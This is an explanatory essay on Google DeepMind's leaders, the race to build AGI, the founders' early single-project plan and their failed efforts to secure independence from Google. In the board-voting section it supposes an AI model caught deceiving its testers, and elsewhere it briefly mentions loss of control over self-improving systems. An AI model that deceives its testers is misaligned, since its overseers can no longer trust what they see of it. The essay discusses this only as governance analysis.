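# Google DeepMind's leaders on building AGI jointly or ahead of rivals

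## DeepMind, its leaders and the choice between a joint effort and a lead

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. They set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities. Hassabis has often said that he would have liked researchers to take the last steps towards AGI slowly and together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Until August 2026 he also ran one of the companies competing to build it first. Whether running that company was consistent with his preference for a joint effort depends largely on what the company would do with a lead.

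### The company and the people who speak for it

DeepMind's founders were open about their aim from the beginning. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching puzzled British investors in 2010 on a business plan to solve intelligence, by which he meant AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. For a decade the company's best-known results were specialised systems, such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Then chatbots turned general-purpose AI into a commercial product. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other large AI research team, and Google DeepMind (2023) published Hassabis's note explaining the merger to staff. The combined unit makes Gemini, a family of models that competes with OpenAI's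 GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Any promise Hassabis made after that date therefore comes from someone who advises on strategy and is no longer in charge of the models.

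Legg is Chief AGI Scientist. He also edits the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that launched in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Suleyman, the third founder, moved from DeepMind to a post at Google at the end of 2019, left Google in 2022 and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Mallaby (2026) interviewed him and other critics for *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis. The book also draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, which makes it the fullest account of DeepMind's early years but also means it relies heavily on his memory.

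Two researchers also matter for the argument. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, joined DeepMind in 2021 to work on governance and long-term strategy. Rohin Shah works on technical safety, the research meant to keep AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. He and his colleague Anca Dragan wrote one of the first essays for the DeepMind Institute, about keeping AI models' written reasoning open to inspection. The institute says that its essays, including Hassabis's, present their writers' ideas and not Google's official view, so his proposals there do not commit the company.

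### What they mean by AGI, and when they expect it

Constantin reported that the institute's launch essay, by Hassabis, Legg and Manyika, defines AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Hassabis has proposed a test that demands more than good exam scores: whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

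Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have moved closer. In the Stanford conversation, while still chief executive, he expected it around 2030, plus or minus a year. In October 2026, as chair, he expected it in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, took these words from a Wall Street Journal profile and noted that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the shift is less clear than its direction.

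Legg has been steadier in his forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that his median forecast for AGI has been 2028 for decades, meaning he thinks it equally likely to arrive before or after that date. But his recent forecasts are for something easier to achieve than Hassabis's AGI. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he distinguished "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which would also match exceptional feats such as inventing a scientific theory. He would accept that a system was minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of ordinary tasks and teams with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point. He gave minimal AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

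Legg's date of 2028 is for minimal AGI, whereas Hassabis's AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI. In that interview, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so probably in the early 2030s. Hassabis now expects AGI of roughly that kind sooner than Legg did. Neither thinks AGI has arrived; Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to say so. If Hassabis is right, companies and governments have about three years to agree on any joint approach.

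### Race, endgame and the meanings of a lead

The endgame is the arrangement for the last steps to AGI: who builds it, how fast and under whose authority. In a race, each developer goes faster than it would choose to without the others. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis described a "double race" in which the companies race one another and the United States races China.

He called the companies' situation a prisoners' dilemma. If two labs each have a finished model that needs three more months of testing, each has a reason to release now whatever the other does, because it gains customers if its rival waits and avoids losing them if its rival releases. So both release, and both end up with a riskier product than if they had agreed to wait. This assumes that each lab would rather both were careful than both rushed. A lab that expected to win the whole contest by rushing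 might not, and an agreement would then have little to offer it. So it matters what winning would bring, and people use the word "lead" for prizes of very different sizes.

A lead can mean a better or more widely used product. Gemini passed 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. Having that many users is worth a great deal of money, but it gives Google no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next. It also doesn't show that Google has the best models, and its next flagship model was months late at the time.

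A lab has a lead, or head start, when it can do now what the others will manage in a few months. Recent head starts have been short. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in Arena's text ranking on 27 September 2026 and that a Gemini model overtook it four days later. Hassabis said at Stanford that the public can use nearly everything the leading labs have, only a few months later than the labs can.

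A decisive lead is an advantage large enough to let its holder determine how AGI arrives. The holder could stop for a year of testing without anyone catching up, or set terms that rivals had to accept. A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if it grows, and the usual reason to think it might is that AI systems could take over AI research. The lab with the best model would then improve its models fastest, and every improvement would speed up the next. But if all the labs speed up equally, a six-month lead stays at six months, and it shrinks if the others can copy or steal the leader's methods. In the institute's launch essay, DeepMind's leaders name loss of control over "future self-improving systems" as a concern, which leaves open whether the leading lab's advantage would grow.

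### Three hopes and one sentence

A company in DeepMind's position can hope to build AGI first and use a decisive lead to be careful on everyone's behalf. It can hope to reach AGI together with others, in a shared project or under rules that bind them all. Or it can hope only to stay near the front and influence how everyone develops AGI, on the theory that governments and rivals listen to the people who build the best models.

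Some statements by Google DeepMind's leaders fit a joint effort to build AGI, and others fit seeking a lead. In the 2023 merger note, Hassabis told his staff that the new unit would get to the future faster and would need to work with greater speed. In September 2026, Manyika told Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that he could not see how to think about safety country by country. In the same interview, Legg called science an international effort, though he was talking about sharing discoveries, not building AGI jointly. At Stanford, Hassabis described Google DeepMind as an important actor but "only one actor", and said he had spent years building influence over how society handles AGI.

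An executive who says "We must be at the frontier" could have any of these three aims. One who hopes to finish first would mean that a more careless company will win otherwise. One who hopes for a joint finish would mean that a lab with nothing to contribute will be left out of the project, and one who wants influence would mean that governments don't consult companies that have fallen behind. Pichai wrote something similar to his staff in August 2026, when he told them to speed up and "stay focused on the AI frontier", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. He may have meant none of the three, since a company with shareholders has an ordinary commercial reason to want the best model.

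Google's conduct while in the lead would show whether it hoped to finish first, finish jointly or have influence. If it were a year ahead and hoped to finish first, it would use the year to extend its lead or to test alone. If it hoped to finish jointly, it would offer to give up part of the lead in exchange for an agreement with its rivals. If it wanted influence, it could give up most of the lead, because a close second would be listened to nearly as much. A trailing company would try to catch up whichever of these it wanted. Statements about the frontier are therefore least informative about a company's intentions when it is trailing, as Google was for most of 2026.

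### Where Google stood in late 2026

In May 2026 Pichai said that Google's next major release would come in June. Observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Meanwhile, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. By September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* stated that Google had fallen behind both companies.

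Google answered on 30 September with Gemini 4 Argon, which it first released only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google reported better results than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees found the model lacking, which the company denied. In the first broad outside comparison, on 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Argon 50 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places.

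Two days later Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Martindale (2026) reported was narrowly ahead of Opus 5.5 in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. On 17 November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Carbon, on 60 points, was behind both and one point above Opus 5.5. In three weeks Google had gone from eight points behind Opus 5.5, then the leader, to ahead of it, before two newer models overtook Google.

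Other measures from that month gave different orders, though most put Google behind. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also topped the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. It called Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released on 19 November, an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Arena's voters rated Google's models more highly. 杨 reported that Gemini models held the first three places in the text table of 22 November, while Fable 5.2 led a separate table for agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), with Neon second.

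Google was thus a close competitor in late 2026, first among companies by some measures and second or third by others, and the rankings changed within weeks. Nothing in these results suggests that any company held a decisive lead. They are weaker evidence about that than about the rankings, because they compare only models that the companies had chosen to show to outsiders, and a lab pulling ahead through automated research would see its lead first in models it had kept internal.

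## The founders' early plan for a single AGI project

DeepMind's founders first hoped to avoid a race by having no rivals. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His idea combined the space station where gifted children train for war in *Ender's Game*, a novel that meant a lot to him, with the secret New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. At a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis saying that DeepMind's first London office was near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hassabis thought the location was perfect because DeepMind was "the new Manhattan Project".

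Mallaby calls the idea the singleton vision. Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed him, describes DeepMind's version as one safety-minded lab developing AGI on behalf of all humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton", uses it for something much larger, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that is strong enough to prevent threats to its own position and solve the major problems of global coordination. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine that nobody could resist. A lab could therefore build the only AGI without becoming a singleton if governments carried on as before, and a world authority could license a dozen AGI projects. A single project becomes a singleton only if AGI gives its owner a decisive lead and the owner uses that lead to rule. Much of the quarrel over DeepMind's plan was about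 that possibility.

### Why one team might be safer

The argument for a single project works only if four premises are all true: developers who race take less care, a sole developer has nobody to race, the people who can build AGI are few enough to gather in one place, and the team that gathers them can be trusted with the result.

The claim that racing reduces care has the most support. Hassabis still held it as chief executive in February 2025, when he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The best example in Mallaby's book is ChatGPT, which OpenAI hurried out in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Believing there was a race was enough to speed OpenAI up. Google then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which *Book Review: The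 Infinity Machine* (2026) calls unreliable and "downright annoying". These products were not very dangerous. Their hasty releases make it plausible that labs would also hurry with AGI, but a lab might behave differently if it thought a mistake could kill people.

A single AGI project avoids a race only as long as nobody else starts one. In 2010 that took no effort, because hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that researchers used to roll their eyes at the idea and walk away, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. The successes that attracted them also made it more likely that someone would start a competitor. Even Google ran two AI teams, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in 2023. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the two teams competed and disliked each other.

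DeepMind's rivals agreed that talent was scarce. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that they start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could get many of the top fifty or so researchers, according to the email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If only about fifty people matter, one employer can hope to hire most of them. But a rival needs just a few to get started, and a company, unlike a wartime government, can do little to stop people leaving. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, although Google tried hard to keep him. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman then heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the new lab. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that they would either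 get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", in an email quoted by PC Gamer.

For a while, computing power was a better barrier to rivals. Hassabis turned down Musk's offer to buy DeepMind partly because Musk had so few computers. As late as 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. Microsoft supplied much of the money.

Trust is the hardest premise to establish, because the team can't establish it just by being sincere. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby points out that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety, that Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. He calls this a "competitive safety thing". Twice, well-informed people who shared a leading lab's worries about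 AI decided they couldn't rely on that lab, and each time they founded a competitor.

OpenAI's founders also had an objection that would apply to any single project, however well-meaning. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes a dinner at which Musk and Altman compared having a few AI systems controlled by big corporations with having many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would be safer because each would check the others.

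The two sides disagree about whether other AI systems could stop a bad one in time, and the choice between one lab and several depends on the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that ten labs each have an independent 2% chance of making a terrible mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If any such mistake would kill everyone, a single lab with the same 2% risk would be much safer, and it would probably be more careful as well. But if nine working systems could contain the damage done by the tenth, ten labs might be safer than one, because no other system could contain a lone lab's mistake.

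### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind tried to win outsiders' trust. When Google bought the company, Google's co-founder Larry Page agreed to set up a safety board, and Hassabis invited Musk to join it, partly to head off hard feelings over his failed bid for DeepMind, according to *Book Review*. Mallaby dates the board's meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to August 2015. Isaacson lists Musk, Hassabis, Page, Google's chair Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others as attending. DeepMind laid out its plans, but the board never met again, and Musk concluded that it was more or less a sham.

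In December, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby compares the effect on people who believed in a single AGI project to the Fall in the Garden of Eden. Hassabis also had a personal grievance, because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and believed they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him.

The order of events matters to this accusation. If the meeting was in August, Altman had suggested a rival project to Musk almost three months earlier, so DeepMind's presentation can't have given them the idea. But Musk would then have attended one lab's confidential briefing while considering whether to start another, which is close to what Hassabis resented. In Isaacson's account, the meeting came first, and Musk, disappointed, began to host dinners about countering Google before he took his worries to President Obama in May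 2015. In that version, Musk tried working through the board, lost faith in it and looked for an alternative. Mallaby's version makes the charge of betrayal stronger, but it relies on Hassabis's side of the story, and Mallaby never interviewed Altman.

Musk's stated reason was that he didn't trust Google, especially Page. Isaacson writes that at Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk told Hassabis over Skype, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Musk later said that no "countervailing" force would have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about safety, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Altman made a similar argument in an email of May 2015, saying that somebody was going to build AI and it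 should be someone other than Google.

Some of the distrust was of Hassabis himself. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Altman's co-founders recalled his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. PC Gamer asks whether it was Hassabis or Google that really bothered the billionaires, but the answer makes little difference to judging the plan. Google owned DeepMind, so even a perfectly trustworthy Hassabis couldn't have promised how Google would use AGI, and he had enough doubts of his own to begin seeking partial independence from Google that same year. Musk's motives were mixed, since he had wanted to own DeepMind himself, but his worry about Google could still be right.

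OpenAI's founders planned something that looked a lot like what they objected to. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a small elite team under a five-person governance group that included both men. According to emails published by OpenAI, in November 2015 Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders. He also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This veto was a safeguard on paper, but the founders would have held it themselves.

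OpenAI's openness was provisional. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous", as Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) shows. He linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, which Sutskever summarized for his colleagues. The essay argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. Such sudden improvement would also weaken checks and balances, because other labs would have no time to react. Sutskever didn't dispute this. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

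### A joint effort or a bid for the lead

Whether a single project is collaborative depends on who may join, who governs it and what happens to those outside. Hassabis's picture of scientists at a secluded centre left most of this vague, but DeepMind's practice clarified some of it. Talented researchers could join as employees of a Google subsidiary, but their countries and former labs got no vote. Google owned whatever they built. The safety board let a few outsiders give their views, and these were wealthy technologists whom DeepMind's or Google's leaders already knew. Those who didn't join the project would fall behind.

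The Manhattan Project was an odd model for avoiding a race. It brought together scientists from several countries, including refugees from Nazi Europe, but they joined to get the bomb before Germany did. The United States also kept the work secret from its ally the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. Like the Manhattan Project, DeepMind's plan combined cooperation among scientists with a bid for a decisive lead over everyone else.

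The invitations to Musk and Hoffman are the best evidence for a more generous reading. A company that cared only about winning wouldn't have shown its plans to men rich enough to copy them. But a joint project would also have given them some power over DeepMind's decisions, such as a vote on when to stop. Without that, the founders were seeking a decisive lead that they meant to use carefully.

OpenAI's founding ended DeepMind's hope of having no rivals, but DeepMind could still hope to stay far ahead of them. Mallaby said at the Council that DeepMind was so far ahead in 2016 that OpenAI worried it only slightly, and that it stayed calm until ChatGPT. In May 2026 Altman testified that he almost hadn't started OpenAI because Google seemed too far ahead, according to CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Yet Google's strength was also the reason he and Musk gave for starting it.

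### "Avengers assembled"

Hassabis still wanted to gather the best scientists, but now at the end of the process. On *DeepMind: The Podcast* in March 2022, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at some point, and he answered, "Potentially." He expected a grey zone shortly before AGI, when systems would begin to seem strange. The signs he would look for included a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, and a system that chose its own problem to solve. At that point, he thought, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's greatest minds to help, which he called "'Avengers assembled' of the scientific world", and had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than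 the Riemann hypothesis.

The elite group and the concentrated effort both come from the earlier plan. He did not say who would have to stop, and readers of the transcript asked whether he meant a pause at DeepMind or everywhere. They also asked why the great minds should wait for the grey zone if the work was so urgent. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he may not have needed to choose between a pause at DeepMind and a pause everywhere, because a lab that believed it was well ahead could imagine pausing alone and still finishing first. Once OpenAI had caught up, a pause at DeepMind would mostly have let someone else take the last steps.

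By August 2024, Demis Hassabis wanted the "Avengers" to work through an international body like CERN for the final few years before AGI, as he explained in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024). He also rejected one system for everybody. Countries would cooperate to build AGI on designs they knew to be safe, and then people and nations could have their own AIs. This plan keeps the single project but drops any singleton in Bostrom's sense, at least once the work is finished. Until then, the project's members would still decide when a design was safe enough to share, and with whom.

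## The attempt to make DeepMind independent of Google

OpenAI's founders said they couldn't trust Google with AGI, and DeepMind's founders weren't sure they could either. They sold their company to Google in January 2014 and spent much of the next seven years looking for a legal way to limit Google's control over any AGI they built. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from three journalists. Hal Hodson profiled DeepMind in 2019 for 1843, The Economist's magazine. Parmy Olson broke the news of the failed talks in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and later wrote a book about Hassabis and Altman. Mallaby retold the story in his biography, and the magazine Colossus ran an excerpt about it. Hodson and Olson relied heavily on anonymous sources, whereas Mallaby could ask Hassabis and Suleyman.

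### What Google agreed to in 2014

DeepMind sold itself partly because it was struggling to keep its staff. On the podcast Keen On America, Olson said larger companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times what it could pay. Facebook offered $800 million for the company, but Mark Zuckerberg refused the founders' condition, an ethics board with some independent members and legal control of any AGI. Google accepted the condition and offered $650 million. (Hodson puts the price at $600 million.) If Olson is right about Facebook's offer, the founders and their investors gave up at least $150 million to get the board, which suggests they were serious about it. But Google had other attractions, including its computers and Larry Page, who had been interested in AI for years.

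Google also reportedly promised that DeepMind's technology would have no military use. The ethics board was meant for decisions that nobody could foresee, unlike military use, which could be named and banned in advance.

In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson described a contract he called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of the Ethics Board. According to a person familiar with the deal, senior London barristers drew up the contract, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer his detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the start.

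Olson told Keen On America that the board "never actually happened", while Mallaby says a safety board met once, at SpaceX. Both accounts could fit a contract that gave a board power over AGI, because the board would have had almost nothing to do while there was no AGI. The sources do disagree about how strong the contract was. Hodson's source thought it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Olson, in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, calls the ethics boards that Hassabis and Altman set up flimsy.

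The founders' behaviour supports Olson. If they already had firm legal control of AGI, they had much less reason to spend years negotiating for it. A contract limited to AGI requires somebody to decide when a system counts, so Google could have sold a very capable system for years while maintaining that it wasn't AGI yet. Google was also DeepMind's only shareholder. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and DeepMind's directors would have had to sue Google if it broke its promise.

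### An Alphabet company

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. Google became Alphabet's largest business, and ventures such as Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, could become separate companies alongside it. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to gain partial independence, and Mallaby dates their campaign for it, which they called Project Mario, to that year. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*, writes that Google's leaders proposed making DeepMind an "Alphabet company" more than two years after the sale, so probably in 2016.

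As an Alphabet company, DeepMind would have kept its own profit-and-loss accounts and dealt with Alphabet directly. This would have protected it from Google's managers, who couldn't have moved its researchers onto an advertising project, but not from Alphabet, which would still have owned it and chosen its board.

The plan also required DeepMind to look like a business. Suleyman set up a division called Applied to find uses for its research in health care, energy and robotics. A separate team of about twenty people improved YouTube's recommendations and the targeting of Google's advertisements. A source who knew the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half the money these improvements brought in. Hundreds of other researchers kept working on AGI.

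DeepMind's accounts, the firmest evidence available, show that it was far from covering its costs. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, Hodson reports. Researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated", meaning cut back by Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer. By 2019 the loss was £477 million, or about $660 million. Even with separate accounts, DeepMind would still have had to ask its owner for money every year.

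Google's leaders then withdrew the offer. According to Olson, they did so because AI, and DeepMind with it, had become more important than ever to Google's business, and DeepMind's success had made it harder to let go.

### The global interest company

According to Olson, Google's leaders next suggested that DeepMind could partly separate, with its own trustees to oversee the development of superintelligence, while Alphabet kept a stake. The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms. They decided against an ordinary non-profit and devised what they called a global interest company, or GIC.

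The law had no such category, so the lawyers would have had to put one together from existing forms. In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business and can vote out its directors. Many British charities are instead companies with members but no shares, so nobody can buy control of them or collect dividends. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises Olson's 2021 report, the founders at one stage suggested a non-profit's legal structure, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control AI that powerful. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out as another of their options. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have kept shares and any votes attached to them. In a company without shares, it could have influenced DeepMind only through its money, its contracts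 and any board seats that the rules gave it.

The GIC was somewhere between the two. The founders compared it to a branch of the United Nations. Six wholly independent trustees, whose names and decisions would be public, would keep it to its social and ethical mission. The founders approached a former US vice president, a former CIA head and Barack Obama, and a well-informed source told Olson that several of those they asked had accepted. Most of the company's money and researchers would go to problems such as disease and climate change. In return for its support, Alphabet would get an exclusive licence to the AI advances that DeepMind made to improve Google's search engine.

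That licence weakens the comparison with the United Nations. AGI would improve almost anything, including a search engine, so DeepMind and Alphabet would have had to agree on where Alphabet's rights stopped. An exclusive licence also normally excludes everyone else, so if this one had covered AGI, DeepMind might have needed Alphabet's permission to share its work with another lab, even in a joint project to make the last steps towards AGI safer. The GIC would have let more people supervise DeepMind, but it offered rival labs and foreign governments no part in building AGI.

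Google seemed willing to pay for it. Olson reports, citing someone familiar with the document, that Google's leaders signed a term sheet promising DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. Hassabis told colleagues that Pichai himself had signed it, so that detail is second-hand. The money would have come to $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. A term sheet sets out what two parties expect to put in a later contract. The founders took this one as proof that Google was serious this time, but it wasn't legally binding and committed Google to very little.

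### Nine seats and a dangerous product

An operating board of nine would have run the new company, deciding by majority vote. Olson names six members: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for DeepMind, and Page, Pichai and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, for Alphabet. The other three were to be independent commercial directors.

DeepMind might build an assistant that Google wants in its search engine within a month, while DeepMind's researchers, who have caught it deceiving its testers, want another year. If each side voted together, Google would have three votes for release and DeepMind three against, so the side that persuaded two of the three independent directors would win. This would be much better for DeepMind than being a wholly owned subsidiary, whose owner can get its way by replacing the directors. But three outsiders would then make the most important decision in the company.

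The independent directors' backgrounds would matter a great deal. Commercial directors know about budgets, contracts and competitors. They would have to take DeepMind's word about the deception and Google's word about what a year's delay would cost, and they would probably find Google's claim easier to judge. So the right to choose or remove the independents could give a side more influence than its own three seats.

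The rules about what happens without a majority would matter too. If one independent member abstains and the other two disagree, the vote is tied four to four and any motion fails. Google then can't release the assistant if it needs the board's approval, but it can if the licence allows any release the board doesn't forbid. DeepMind and Google could therefore have agreed on every board member and still disagreed about which of these rules applied, which would decide the outcome in this case.

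DeepMind's three votes weren't certain to go the same way, either. Suleyman thought that Hassabis's idea of calling in the world's best scientists near AGI relied too much on theory, and that people had to govern AI as well. If one founder had sided with Google, Google would have needed only one independent's vote. If Suleyman's seat had belonged to him personally, his later move to Google would have given one of DeepMind's votes to a Google executive.

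The six trustees might have stopped a mistake by the operating board, but only if they had the power to overrule it. They could also have split three against three, and the outcome would again have depended on the default.

### After the vote

If DeepMind won and the assistant stayed in the laboratory, DeepMind would still, in practice, need Google's computers to train its next model. Without cutting DeepMind off, Google could give its own projects priority for six months, and no director could easily prove that this was a punishment. The $15 billion would help only if the contract required Google to keep paying after losing a vote, and if DeepMind could spend the money on another company's computers.

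Pay was another source of pressure. Hodson reported that Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth around £100 million, and cited a source close to the company who said Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment. Google could also hire DeepMind's researchers into Google Brain, where the board had no say.

Google Brain was a bigger problem for the plan than money or computers. The vote would bind DeepMind, but Google could build a similar assistant itself. Google's researchers in California had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most chatbots since. A safety board at DeepMind could therefore control how AGI arrived only if nobody else could build it. The founders' original plan for a single project had the same weakness.

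Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals on Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 he wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up an independent panel to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers that a company's outside directors have. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at this and that Bracken quit in December 2017, worried that the panel was window-dressing. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members could criticise the company in public.

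In November 2018 Google moved DeepMind Health into its new health division. The hospitals had three days' notice, according to documents Hodson cites from freedom-of-information requests. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service didn't mean Google could use the patient data in other products. So the promise may have been kept in a narrow sense. But the panel could only complain in public; it had no vote on who would own the division and couldn't stop the transfer. Unlike the panel, the GIC's directors would have had real votes, but they would still have needed control of the computers and data to make a decision last.

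### The money to walk away

The founders also considered leaving Google. The Colossus excerpt from Mallaby's book describes a plan to raise about $5 billion from outside investors and start again. Reid Hoffman offered $1 billion of it, even though Hassabis believed that Hoffman had double-crossed him by backing OpenAI.

The plan made sense mainly because of DeepMind's staff. If the founders had resigned, Google would have kept the company's code, models and patents, but a mass departure would have left it with few of the people who had made the laboratory famous. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and he thought Google would rather have them working for it at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. The threat to leave could be useful even if the founders never carried it out, as long as Google believed that they had the money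 and that the staff would follow.

Five billion dollars would have covered losses at DeepMind's 2019 rate for about seven and a half years. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because a new laboratory would have had to buy or rent computers at market prices and do without Alphabet's payments. It would eventually have needed more funding. Olson's book describes OpenAI facing the same problem. OpenAI began as a non-profit so that no company could control its work, ran short of money after Musk left, and made a large deal with Microsoft. DeepMind's founders could have left Google only to negotiate with a similar company a few years later.

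Hoffman's money would also have changed the safety problem. Investors who put $5 billion into a laboratory usually want a return, or at least a say in how it is run. If they had asked for board seats, the founders would have had the same argument about votes with new people. Had the investors made no demands, the founders would have been almost free of outside control, which was what Musk and Altman had feared about Hassabis.

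### From Scotland to the end of the talks

In 2017 the founders told their staff that DeepMind was going to separate from Google. Olson said on Keen On America that they flew everyone to a retreat in Scotland for the announcement, that the staff loved it, and that Google had already agreed. In Colossus, however, Mallaby writes that Google replied to DeepMind's proposal with heavy markup.

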